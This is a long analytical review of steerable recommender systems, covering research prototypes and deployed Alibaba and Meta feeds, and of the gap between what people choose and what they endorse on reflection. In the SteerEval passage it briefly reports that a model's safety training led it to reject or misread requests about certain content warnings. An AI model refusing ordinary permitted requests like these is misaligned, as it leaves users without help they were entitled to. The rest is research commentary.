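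The reply is weaker for new users, who have no history of clicks, and for chatbots, because people tell them worries that never showed up in a feed. For those cases, Ludwig and colleagues suggest a different defence. They argue that people are easier to fool than algorithms, as spam filters show, and that models already seem able to see through some of the ways firms obscure their offers. A model working for the viewer could detect that true crime keeps appearing at five past ten and remove it. This would work only if the app's owner didn't control the model and the app let it change the feed.

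## Experimental feeds that follow written requests

Several research groups have built *steerable recommenders*, which let users change how a feed is ranked by writing what they want. Their experiments mostly measure whether the feed matches the request. A feed that does can still widen the gap between what people choose and what they endorse on reflection, for example if a tired viewer asks for something gripping at midnight. Some experiments also ask people whether they liked the result. That comes closer to measuring reflective preferences, but people usually answer within minutes, which leaves little time for reflection.

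### From a sentence to a score

CTRL-Rec, the method of Carroll and colleagues, adds one term to the usual ranking formula:

score(u, i, r) = score_base(u, i) + w_control × v(u, i, r)

Here score_base is the usual score, and *r* is the user's written request. The new term, *v*, estimates how satisfied the user would be with item *i*, given that request. Its weight, w_control, sets how much stated goals count.

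The obvious way to estimate *v* is to ask a language model about every item each time someone makes a request. With ten million items, that would take ten million model calls per request. CTRL-Rec instead collects a sample of the language model's judgements in advance and trains a much cheaper system to imitate them. For films, this took four steps:

1. A language model wrote a summary of each of about 87,000 films, covering its plot, tone and likely audience.
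2. A second model wrote sample requests of ten kinds. Some were for one evening ("need something short"), some were standing rules, and some were aspirational, such as asking for help to appreciate a new kind of film.
3. A third model rated how well randomly chosen films matched the requests, which produced 220,000 training examples.
4. The researchers used these examples to train two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. One handles requests and the other handles films. Training adjusts both until multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and adding up the results, roughly reproduces the rating.

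If a request becomes (2, −1), for example, a film with the list (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 = 5, and a film with the list (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 = −1. Real lists are much longer. The system computes the films' lists ahead of time, so a new request needs only one new list and some multiplication. Carroll and colleagues estimate that with ten million items and a thousand simultaneous requests, this method would be at least a hundred million times more efficient than asking the language model directly.

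In the third step, *v* measures how well a film fits a request, which is only a proxy for the person's satisfaction. If someone asks for the wrong thing, a more accurate *v* will make the feed deliver it more reliably.

### Reaching items that the feed would have dropped

Large services choose what to show in two stages. The retrieval stage selects a small pool from a catalogue of perhaps billions of items, and the ranking stage puts that pool in order. If our viewer asks for the physics lectures they have never watched, retrieval based on past behaviour will probably have left all of those lectures out of the pool, and the ranking stage can't add them.

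CTRL-Rec needs little enough computation to score items during retrieval, so a request can change which items are considered as well as how they are ranked. Carroll and colleagues tested it only on the film catalogue, which is tiny compared with a video app's, and on well-known films that had probably appeared in the language models' training data, so its performance on new uploads is still unknown.

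A browser extension can't change which posts a platform retrieves. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built one that reorders a person's X feed by values they choose from a list of 78, such as "wisdom" or "cheerful". The extension collects about 70 posts from the feed, and a language model labels how strongly each post expresses each chosen value, from 0 to 2. The extension then multiplies each label by the weight the user has set for that value, between −1 and 1, and adds up the results to score the post. The formula doesn't include engagement, but X's own ranking has already picked the 70 posts, so asking for wisdom has no effect if none of them expresses it.

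The size of the weight can also mislead. In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues set w_control to 0.995 and blended each film's position in two lists, one for the request and one for engagement. They describe the blend as an interpolation, which suggests that engagement had a weight of only 0.005. Yet engagement could still change the order, because the lists are so long. Suppose film A is 10th for the request and 50,000th for engagement, while film B is 200th and 1,000th:

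A: 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 50,000 = 260

B: 0.995 × 200 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 204

Lower numbers rank higher, so film B appears first even though it fits the request less well. A company could truthfully say it puts 99% of the weight on what users ask for and still let engagement determine many close rankings.

### Which requests the feeds obey

Carroll and colleagues first tested how far a request could move a feed. They picked pairs of users from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and tried to make one user's top ten recommendations resemble the other's. Filters for genre and decade already removed much of the distance between the two lists. A language model then played a user who could see the target list and wrote up to three requests, checking the result after each. These requests removed 30% of the remaining distance for pairs with similar tastes, and up to about 45% for pairs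 whose tastes differed more.

The simulated user started from some or all of the best filter settings, and the researchers kept its most successful request, so some improvement was likely. Unlike the simulated user, real users can't see the list they are aiming for. The test shows that requests can produce feeds that filters can't, but it doesn't test whether anyone would be glad to have those feeds. The target feed was based on another person's engagement.

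Requests to see less of something are harder to follow than requests to see more, and they matter a great deal to people trying to cut back. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested both. A language model wrote a short profile of each user's taste from 50 films the user had rated. The researchers then added a sentence to the profile, such as one saying that the user doesn't want to see mystery films, and had the system re-rank 100 films, half of which had the genre or content warning named in that sentence. The tests covered 19 genres and 75 content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where volunteers record upsetting things in films.

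The published results give the change in the chance that a film with the feature ranks above one without it. Since there were 50 films of each kind, each percentage point is equivalent to moving the films with the feature by half a place on average. Converted in this way, the results are:

| Feature | Places up when the user asks for more | Places down when the user asks for less |
|---|---|---|
| Genres | 5.5 | 3.3 |
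| Content warnings | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Genres, with labels supplied | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Content warnings, with labels supplied | 6.1 | 8.6 |

If the films started in random order, a system that followed requests perfectly would move them by 25 places. The system usually moved films in the right direction, but someone who asked to avoid a content warning would hardly notice the change. For example, a request to avoid films in which the dog dies moved those films down by about a twentieth of a place.

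The lower two rows show why. In those tests, Zhou and colleagues told the ranking model which films had the feature, and requests to avoid content warnings became about ten times as effective. The model had interpreted the request reasonably well but lacked information about which films contained a dead dog. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, was also small and worked from titles and short descriptions. A larger model would probably have more information about the films, and a service could have a model process every video once and store the labels. Both would be gains from capability that don't involve a better understanding of the user.

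The ranking method can also cause failures. When the researchers used an off-the-shelf embedding model to rank films instead, asking for less of something moved it up the ranking by an average of 2.4 places. Such models place texts on the same topic close together, so a profile containing "no mysteries" is closer to mysteries than one that doesn't mention them. CTRL-Rec also uses embeddings, but it trains them on judgements about requests that include things to avoid. This should help, though its main tests don't give separate results for those requests.

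Zhou and colleagues dropped 53 of their original 128 content warnings because the model often rejected or badly misread the related requests, especially those for more films involving prejudice, graphic imagery or certain mental health topics. They attribute this to the model's safety training.

Some requests are outside the scope of all these tests. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who doesn't want encouragement to watch more than two films a week, and Carroll and colleagues leave out requests about the mix of a whole feed. The tests also don't cover our viewer's most important request, to stop at eleven. Each clip may fit the viewer's wishes when judged alone, but the harm comes from showing the fortieth. A system that only scores clips one at a time can't represent that harm, however well it interprets the request.

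### Whether people can see the difference

Values are vaguer than genres, so a value-based feed depends on whether the model labels posts as the user would. Kolluri and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of five human raters for 12 of the values, using 30 posts for each. The model's labels matched the raters' average on whether the value was present 81.2% of the time, ranging from 68.8% to 100% depending on the value. Its ratings of the value's strength were off by 0.45 on the scale from 0 to 2, while a single human rater differed from the other four by 0.61. The model's labels therefore reflect the average person's reading of a post fairly well, though a given user may read it differently.

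*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), a companion project to Alexandria with several of the same researchers, tested the whole process. It used 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. In the first experiment, 141 American X users saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one that put posts expressing a particular value first. Participants correctly picked the feed with more of that value 76.1% of the time. They were right 90% of the time for "connection to nature", but did no better than guessing for "respect".

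In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and later tried to recognise the feed that followed their settings. Those who had moved one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one. Guessing would give 50%, so these figures overstate how often people recognised their feed. If people who couldn't tell the difference guessed, then people recognised their feed in about 45% of trials with one slider and 23% with more than one.

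This measures whether users thought the feed did what they asked. It didn't require them to say which feed they preferred. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also report that the order of the value-based feeds was almost uncorrelated with X's order, and conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would also be almost uncorrelated with X's order, so this result alone can't show that the new order was better.

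Some evidence suggests that the settings reflected more than a passing mood. Among 47 people who could move all the sliders, the settings correlated with their answers to a standard questionnaire about personal values (0.39 on average). But they had filled in the questionnaire just before using the sliders, which may have prompted them to be consistent.

### Whether people were satisfied

Carroll and colleagues directly asked 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, about their satisfaction. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films using only genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the filters plus CTRL-Rec, in varying order. The recommendations drew on their past ratings. After each session they answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and the system logged how many recommended films they marked as "Interested" or "Watched".

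| Measure | Filters only | Filters and CTRL-Rec | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to control | 4.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Able to express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Effort needed | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% | No |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% | Yes |

A sample of 19 is enough to detect a large difference when each person tries both versions. The three-point rise in how well people could express their preferences is very unlikely to be due to chance. The results for control and satisfaction only just met the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05 (both were 0.046), and slightly different answers from one or two people might have made them miss it.

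The CTRL-Rec study found no reduction in engagement, but with 19 people it was much too small to support the claim that CTRL-Rec works without reducing engagement. An experiment of that size has roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations and will often miss smaller ones. A company would care about a fall in viewing far smaller than that. The study also counted pressing a button to show interest in a film as engagement, which is closer to a stated preference than to watch time.

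The satisfaction score is also hard to interpret because participants could see which version had the text box, and many were film enthusiasts who probably enjoy describing films. They had not yet watched any of the recommended films. Some of the extra satisfaction may also have come from seeing fewer films they already knew, which a service could achieve without a language model. Choosing a film for later is already a calm decision, so the study provides little evidence about how people would use such a feed late at night.

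Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people who tried Alexandria on their own feeds. Many felt more in control, and ten preferred the full list of 78 values to a shorter list from a single theory, though this doesn't show whether they preferred Alexandria to X's ordinary ranking. In a further experiment, 257 people used either the full list or a shorter one for ten minutes. They tended to ask for more cheerful, useful and high-quality posts and for less spam.

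That experiment also shows how much a stated preference can depend on the options people are given. People with a short list that included "equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, but people with the full list gave it only 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the second group found more precise ways to say the same thing, such as "broadminded" or "compassion". They may well be right, but it would be a mistake to design a feed that treats either number as a person's considered view of equality.

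### Living with a feed for longer

The study that comes closest to measuring reflective satisfaction lasted days instead of minutes. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) had 15 people build feeds on Bluesky, a social network that allows outsiders to supply the ranking. The user describes a feed in ordinary language, and a language model proposes sources and rules about what to include or limit. The model then scores each post against those rules. The user also decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count, so the user, not the company, sets the weight on stated goals.

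The feeds followed users' instructions fairly well. Seven raters checked 420 posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds against those instructions and judged that 70% were relevant and 7% should have been left out.

Participants used their feeds for a median of 11 days and then discussed them in an interview. Several said they had found posts they would otherwise have missed, or had finally got rid of political posts by people whose research they wanted to follow. Bonsai doesn't learn from an individual's behaviour, and one participant liked being able to reply to a post without worrying that the feed would then show them more like it.

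Writing the instructions also made some people uneasy. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict because it was harming their mental health, but felt it would be wrong to put that in writing. Their instructions might have described the person they thought they ought to be, and a feed that followed those instructions would have made the participant feel worse.

These interviews are better evidence of considered views than a rating after eight minutes, but there were few participants, and all but one were academics. The researchers had no comparison group and didn't measure regret. They logged how often people loaded their feeds, which ranged from 8 to 264 times a week, but a high count could mean either that someone valued the feed or that they couldn't stop checking it.

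The participants differed more clearly in effort than in satisfaction. Four worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five were content with their first attempt and changed little. The other six found their first feed inadequate and either built another or gave up. One of them had asked for local people and for accounts their friends followed, and the system tried to fulfil the request even though it had no data on either. Another went back to the ordinary feed of accounts they followed, because improving the new one would have taken the time they hoped it would save.

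## Deployed feeds that follow written requests

Alibaba and Meta have published results from three steerable recommenders that serve real users. Months of A/B tests on huge numbers of ordinary users can detect changes of 1% or less, which the small studies of experimental feeds would have missed. The companies' employees wrote the papers, with university researchers in Alibaba's case, and the companies decided what to measure and publish.

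### What each system does with a request

*Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes RecBot, which lets people type commands into the homepage feed of a large Asian shopping platform. A language model first sorts each command into likes and dislikes. It also separates hard constraints, which software can check exactly, from soft ones, which need judgement. If a shopper asks for "something elegant under $50, but nothing floral", the price limit is a hard constraint, "elegant" is a soft like and "floral" is a soft dislike.

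The system then removes items that break a hard constraint and scores the rest:

score = match with likes − β × similarity to dislikes

The match combines how well an item's description fits the request with how well the item fits the relevant parts of the shopper's history. β sets how much dislikes count. Keeping dislikes in a separate term should avoid the failure that Zhou and colleagues found, in which asking for less of something moved it up the ranking. This matters because about 57% of the commands on the platform were negative.

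RecBot also keeps a shopper's preferences from one command to the next and replaces any they contradict. In one example, a shopper who had been shown short skirts asked for long ones. Over the next rounds they also asked for light blue, a price of around 200 and no floral dresses, and by the fourth round they had a dress they loved.

Meta's system for social media posts takes requests in several forms. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, explain that people can type or speak to an assistant, choose topics in a settings page, or tap one of several short reasons that a language model has written for a particular post. The system keeps a written profile of what each person has asked for. A smaller language model scores candidate posts against the profile and removes those that score below a threshold. The rest are ranked by:

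score = α × fit with the profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

α is the weight on stated goals. Suppose post A has a fit of 0.9 and predicted engagement of 0.2, while post B has a fit of 0.1 and predicted engagement of 0.8. Post A ranks first only if α is above about 0.43. Xu and colleagues don't give the value Meta uses.

The feed applies the threshold before the blend, so it removes any post that clearly matches a dislike, however engaging the post is. A post that matches a like can still rank below more engaging ones. Someone who asks for fewer political videos therefore has more control over this feed than someone who asks for more physics lectures.

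The third system runs on Instagram and Facebook. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes an editable list of interests that sits between a person's history and their feed. Instagram users see the list on a page called "Your Algorithm". The page launched in the United States in December 2025 for Reels, Instagram's short videos, and covered the whole app by June 2026, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated).

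CLEAR builds and uses the list in four steps:

1. A language model reads a person's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words, such as "reality TV".
2. The system searches the person's own history for events that support each interest, and drops interests with fewer than three.
3. The person sees part of the list and can remove entries or type in new ones. These edits override anything the system infers later, until the person changes them.
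4. When someone adds an interest, the system fetches matching videos, boosts them in the ranking and reserves a few of the top positions for them.

The third step keeps people's viewing history from overriding their changes to the list. If our viewer removes politics, another month of watching politics at nine in the evening won't put it back. The fourth step deals with the retrieval problem that limited the browser extensions.

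### Whether requests reach the feed

RecBot mostly does what shoppers tell it to. In an analysis of about 180,000 interactions, human experts judged that the next set of items fully met the shopper's command 88.9% of the time.

Instagram's system also responds quickly. When people added new interests and then watched more than ten videos, they received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of those interests, on average. A separate language model analyzed a sample of the videos that CLEAR had counted as matches and classified 87.2% as on topic.

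Some of these videos would have appeared anyway. To find out how many, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to the full system or to one of four reduced versions, each with one more part switched off than the last. Switching off the ranking boosts lowered same-day delivery by 8.7 percentage points, and switching off the reserved positions as well lowered it by another 11.1 points. Switching off the filters for unwanted topics next made no measurable difference to the delivery of wanted ones. Finally, switching off the dedicated fetching lowered delivery by another 13.7 points.

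Together, the parts therefore added 33.5 points. Without them, perhaps 45% of new interests would still have received a match, but this figure is rough because the experiment used a slightly narrower definition of delivery. The split between the parts also depends on the order in which the researchers switched them off. Switching off fetching first might have caused a larger drop, because the boosts and reserved positions would have had fewer matching videos to promote.

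This is strong evidence that typing in a topic changes the feed. The evidence on getting rid of a topic is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues tested a method that adds to the existing filter by pushing down videos similar to those a person has asked not to see. Compared with the filter alone, the share of unwanted interests that reappeared was 11.8% lower on the same day and 24.0% lower after 28 days. They don't say how often unwanted interests reappeared with the filter alone. If half did, 38% would still reappear after a 24% reduction.

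### Whether people complain less

In the companies' three-month A/B test, RecBot reduced negative feedback by 0.71%. People also clicked on a wider range of product categories (up 1.44%), viewed 0.56% more pages and spent 1.40% more.

Tang and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. They also grouped people by how often they had complained before. Complaints fell by 2.4% to 3.3% in most groups but rose by 1.6% among the heaviest complainers, whom the researchers describe as chronically dissatisfied. But these people may have complained more because they could finally say what was wrong.

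In the comparison between groups, people with the ordinary feed picked complaints from a list, while people with RecBot could type them. Typing takes more effort than tapping, so some RecBot users may have complained less without being any happier.

The rise in sales shows that following requests can pay, at least for a shop. It is weaker evidence that shoppers were glad of what they bought. A purchase usually takes more thought than a swipe, but people regret purchases too. Tang and colleagues don't report the share of items that shoppers sent back, which would have been a useful measure of regret.

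Meta's experiment controls better for the effect of the interface because it included a group that got the new feedback buttons but kept the old ranking. It ran for several months on adult users in the United States and Canada. The table shows how each group differed from users of the ordinary feed.

| Measure | New buttons only | New buttons and new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the interface | +3.30% | +2.90% |
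| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |
| Consumption of new interests | −0.029% (not significant) | +0.16% |

Both groups had the same buttons, but only the second group dismissed and disliked fewer posts, so the reduction came from acting on the feedback.

Xu and colleagues tested only one-tap feedback, in which users picked a reason written by a language model. Users chose the model-written reasons 76% of the time when these appeared beside standard ones such as "spam". The results don't show what happens when people type or speak their own requests. The published results also leave out time spent, so we can't tell whether Meta lost any viewing time by reducing disliked posts.

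### Interests that people disown

CLEAR's list lets people see what the system has inferred from their behaviour and disagree with it. In a study by Guo and colleagues, 393 users rated 7,261 of the interests on their lists and judged about 88.5% accurate.

Users said that 41% of the interests they rejected came from things they had viewed without being personally interested. Another 29% had been passing interests, and 21% were of no personal interest at all. Users rejected only about one interest in nine, so the 41% amounts to roughly 5% of all the interests on the lists.

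These interests had already passed the check for supporting behaviour. The system had reasonably inferred them from real events in the person's history, but the person didn't recognise them as things they cared about. This is a small, direct measurement of the difference between revealed and stated preferences. Some people may have rejected an interest out of embarrassment, which would make the figure too high.

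A larger error is probably in the opposite direction. Users judged whether an interest was accurate, not whether they wanted to see more of it. Our viewer might agree that "true crime" describes them perfectly and still wish the app would stop showing it after ten. These ratings would count that interest as a success, so 88.5% accuracy doesn't mean that people endorse 88.5% of what the system has learned.

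Xu and colleagues found further evidence that behaviour leaves out much of what people say they want. Meta already predicts how likely someone is to press "show less" on a post. Those predictions should be higher for posts that conflict with the person's stated preferences. But the 90th-percentile predictions were almost the same, at 0.199 for posts that conflicted and 0.208 for posts that fitted. Language models decided which posts fitted, so their mistakes affect the comparison, but a predictor that had picked up people's stated dislikes should still have shown a much clearer difference.

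### Liked more but watched less

The most interesting result on the gap between what people choose and what they endorse on reflection comes from a brief comparison in the CLEAR paper. Among Instagram users who had declared at least one interest, Guo and colleagues compared the recommended Reels that matched a declared interest with the other recommended Reels the same group saw.

| Measure | Matched a declared interest | Other recommendations |
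|---|---|---|
| Videos liked | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive taps on content controls for each negative tap | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Viewing time per video shown | 10% lower | — |
| Videos skipped within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points higher | — |

Content controls are buttons that tell Instagram to show more or less of something. About 87% of taps were positive for videos people had asked for, compared with about 75% for other videos.

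The requested videos did better on the more deliberate measures and worse on the more automatic ones. Liking a video or asking for more like it takes a small decision, while viewing time builds up whenever a person doesn't swipe away. We would expect this pattern if ordinary recommendations succeed more through temptation, and requested ones more by matching what people value. The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues leads to the same expectation.

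A feed that ranked by viewing time alone would tend to drop the videos people had asked for. Per video shown, the requested videos gained 0.0165 likes but lost 10% of the average viewing time. A ranking based on both measures would favour the videos people hadn't asked for unless each like counted for more than about six videos' worth of average viewing (0.10 / 0.0165).

But this comparison wasn't randomised, and the two sets of videos differed in many ways besides whether people had asked for them.

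An ordinary recommendation is in the feed because it ranked above other videos, but a requested video may be there because of a boost or a reserved position, so its predicted engagement could have been lower from the start. If Instagram reserved positions for videos about a randomly chosen topic, people would probably spend less time on those too. This could explain the lower viewing time even if temptation played no part. It doesn't explain the extra likes, though, since the usual ranking presumably favours videos that people are likely to like.

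The system may also choose less well within a new interest. A request for painting videos doesn't show whether someone prefers watercolour lessons or restoration videos, so some matches will be bad guesses, which people skip, and others will be just what they wanted. That would raise both skips and likes. But unless people skip more than about two-thirds of ordinary recommendations, an extra 1.6 points of skipping accounts for less than half of the 10% fall in viewing time. People must also have spent less time on the videos they didn't skip.

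That could be because the videos were shorter. People may also press "like" more readily on hobby videos than on news or drama, whether or not they asked for them. Guo and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and report no adjustment for length or topic.

Another explanation is that people press "like" to train the algorithm. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tested this in a laboratory experiment with a custom music player. Participants told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants told that it relied mainly on listening time. Nearly half said they adjusted their behaviour for algorithms in everyday life, and some ignored things they liked so they wouldn't be swamped with more. Someone who has just asked Instagram for running videos is probably more aware than most people that their actions train the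 algorithm, and might press "like" on a mediocre one to get more running videos.

Instagram's design may add to this. The app now labels posts it recommended because of a listed interest, with text such as "From Running", and people can tap the label to change their preferences. If the labels were in use when Meta collected the data, they would have reminded people of their request as they judged each video.

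Strategic liking doesn't entirely undermine the first reading. A person who likes a video to get more of the same is stating a preference about their future feed, which is arguably closer to a reflective preference than a like given out of mild amusement. But if the extra likes were strategic, they wouldn't show that people enjoyed these particular videos more.

Guo and colleagues also compared the requested recommendations with videos that people watched through Instagram's search. The requested recommendations did better on every measure, with 1.9 times as many likes, 26% more viewing time per video and a quick-skip rate 8.4 points lower. People ask for search results too, so a video doesn't hold attention less well just because someone asked for it. People who are searching often want one particular thing and skip everything else. Viewing time therefore depends on what people are doing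 as well as on how tempting the video is.

No rival explanation accounts for the whole pattern alone, but two together easily could, if the boosts lowered viewing time and strategic liking raised the number of likes. The comparison is consistent with the gap and gives a plausible idea of its size, but it can't show that the gap caused the difference.

Guo and colleagues report only how many requests the feeds delivered, but Meta's removal test could tell us more. It randomly assigned users to five versions of the feed, which followed their requests more or less closely. Comparing total viewing time, likes and complaints across the versions would show how following requests affects the whole feed, and would avoid the problem of comparing different videos. Asking a sample of users the next day whether they were glad of the time they spent would come even closer to measuring reflective value.

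### How capable the model has to be

Like CTRL-Rec, all three systems keep the cost of following requests down by training small models for a narrow job.

Guo and colleagues compared CLEAR's 3-billion-parameter model for listing users' interests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that Google released in 2025. Gemini cost about 216 times as much to run in their benchmark. They scored each model's list against interests that users had confirmed or added themselves. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of listed interests that are right with the share of the user's interests that are listed.

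| Model | F1, first ten interests | F1, complete list |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR's 3B model | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Meta's previous model | 0.19 | 0.43 |

The small model did slightly better on the first ten interests, which is what Meta had trained it for, but Gemini did much better on the complete list. The test covered about 250 users per model and the paper gives no margins of error, so the small model's lead might be due to chance. General capability no longer seems to limit performance on a person's most obvious interests, but it still helps with the rest, which may include the minor or unusual interests that a feed is most likely to leave out.

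Shape Your Feed gives a similar result. Meta tested its 8-billion-parameter scoring model on 1,029 examples labelled by people. The model found 75% of the posts that matched a person's profile, while a model almost nine times the size that hadn't been trained for the task found 49%. About a quarter of the posts the smaller model labelled as matches were not. The larger model did slightly better on that measure, but it was too slow and used too much memory to run each time someone opens the app.

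More capable models still help by producing training data for smaller ones. Large models labelled much of the training data for Shape Your Feed, and RecBot's 14-billion-parameter model learned from examples produced by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also simulated shoppers who each wanted a particular product, and each system had five rounds to put that product among its top five suggestions. RecBot succeeded in 35% of sessions with the small model before this training, 38% after it and 41% with GPT-4.1. In a film test where the simulated user changed their mind partway through, the trained small model scored 34% and GPT-4.1 scored 26%.

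Progress at the frontier can therefore make comprehension cheaper even for companies that never run a frontier model in their feeds. However, these tests cover only simple kinds of comprehension. They measure whether a model can name an interest, match a post to it or find a product, not whether it can tell why someone wants to see less of something.

### Topics rather than goals

Almost everything these systems measure is about the kinds of things people want to see. RecBot handles categories, prices and materials. Meta describes "Your Algorithm" and a similar tool, "Dear Algo", on its *User Control* page as ways to enter topics people want to see more or less of.

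Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, points out that the new control doesn't support a request as simple as seeing more posts from the accounts people follow, though following an account is one of the more deliberate choices people make on Instagram.

A request such as "no true crime after ten" doesn't fit CLEAR's format either. The system turns each request into an interest that the person wants or doesn't want, with no place for a time of day. It could wrongly record that the viewer dislikes true crime, or ignore the condition. A request to spend less time on the app isn't about an interest, and none of the three papers tests such a request.

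CLEAR already has part of the mechanism needed to enforce a viewing limit. It counts how much of each declared interest a person has recently seen, and promotes that interest less when the count is high. Meta uses this control to stop one topic from crowding out the others. In a six-day randomised experiment, a faster and better-tuned version led to 15.4% fewer days on which one interest flooded the feed. If Instagram offered the option, a viewer could use the same count to limit themselves to one true-crime video a night. To enforce a bedtime, the system would have to count all viewing and then show nothing more.

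Another limitation, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge, is that few people volunteer requests or feedback, and everyone else mostly gets the ordinary ranking. They suggest that the system ask people what they want when their interests seem to be changing. Someone who has fallen into a nightly habit may be especially unlikely to open a settings page and type a request, but might answer a well-timed question.

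## Whether users can state their goals and keep to them

A well-timed question helps our viewer only if their answer reflects what they would endorse after some thought and the feed still follows it at eleven at night. The argument that more capable AI narrows the gap mostly assumes that both conditions hold.

### Interviewing people about their feeds

Popowski, Wu and colleagues argue in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) that custom feeds often disappoint because people leave out much of what matters to them when describing them. They tested this with 400 American crowdworkers who regularly used X. Everyone first described a feed they would like, with very little guidance, and then described it again in one of two ways. One group got written advice to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel while using it and what to leave out. The other answered questions from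 GPT-5, which covered similar points one at a time and asked how much each answer mattered.

The system turned both descriptions into feeds by filtering and ranking up to 20,000 Bluesky posts. Participants saw their two feeds in random order, rated the top 20 posts in each and said which feed they preferred.

| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
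|---|---|---|---|
| After written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |
| After the interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |

The written advice made no significant difference. After the interview, people liked 56% of the posts, up from 50% in their first feed, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. Many of the gains came from details that people hadn't thought to mention. For example, when one participant asked for news about "my community", the interviewer asked which region they meant.

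The interview also seems to have made people harder to please. They rated even the posts from their first feed lower than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the questions made people think more deeply about what they wanted, which would be a step towards a reflective preference. But fatigue after a longer task could also have lowered their ratings.

The study doesn't show whether people would still have wanted the same feed a week later, because everything happened in one session of about 40 minutes. Participants may also have guessed which feed they had worked harder on. They often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people partly form their preferences during such a conversation, so different examples might have led the same person to a different feed.

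Some people can't describe what they want at all. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, built a system for people who are bored with their feed but don't know what they would like instead. After someone scrolls past about 20 posts, the system offers to tell them what it has noticed, for example that three-quarters of their feed is food and fashion but they tend to pause on travel posts. It then suggests a few directions to click on, asks at most one follow-up question and gradually mixes in new posts. A comparison group had a chat panel with the same language model, but the panel asked "How can I help you?" and waited.

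Each group had 14 people. Those with the guided version looked at 7.4 categories of post on average, compared with 4.1 in the comparison group, and rated the effort at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.5. Half of the comparison group didn't open the chat in the first five minutes, and several of them later said they hadn't known what to say. The two groups felt about equally in control, but a study this small could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more.

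Breadth is a poor measure of what people endorse. The researchers deliberately filled the starting feeds with two or three categories, so a system that mixed in other categories would score well on breadth whether or not anyone valued them. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the AI speaking first and of having suggestions to click on.

Still, showing people their own behaviour and asking about it could help narrow the gap. One participant, who had never counted what they were seeing, heard the AI's description of their feed and thought, "yeah, that's right, and I don't want that". An app could tell our viewer that they watched true crime past eleven on 19 of the last 30 nights, and ask whether they want that to continue.

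### Written instructions compared with past choices

If people are this bad at describing what they want, a system might do better to go by what they have chosen. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two approaches in *Should I State or Should I Show?* They had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. The participants later made 13 similar choices themselves. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict these later choices from the written instructions, and another from the first 13 choices.

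The agent with past choices was right 74% of the time, the agent with instructions 71%, and an agent that knew nothing about the person 65%. Past choices therefore had a small advantage over instructions, about 0.4 of a correct answer over 13 questions. As few as two past choices could match the instructions if the questions weren't too easy.

Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to people's difficulty in putting preferences into words. To test this, they had Claude write a description of each person's preferences based on the first 13 choices. An agent that saw only this description was right 73% of the time, so text can convey nearly everything that the choices did. Participants also had trouble judging which method suited them. When one agent was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which is not significantly different from guessing.

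However, the experiment scores both agents on how well they predict choices, which is a revealed-preference standard. Suppose our viewer asks for no true crime after 10:00 and then watches it at 10:15. An agent that ignored the request and relied on the viewing history would score higher than one that trusted the request.

The problem can arise even with lotteries. Some of the questions test for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. For example, many people prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice, the preference shouldn't change. Past choices had the biggest advantage over instructions among people who often showed such patterns. But when Allais put a problem of this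 kind to the statistician Leonard Savage, Savage gave the inconsistent answers, then decided on reflection that he had made a mistake, so an accurate prediction of his first answers would not have matched what he endorsed.

Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or the wish to look good makes stated and revealed preferences differ. Their lotteries involved little temptation and little reason to try to look good. The result is good evidence that people write poor instructions, but it doesn't show that an agent should follow someone's behaviour rather than their instructions when the two conflict.

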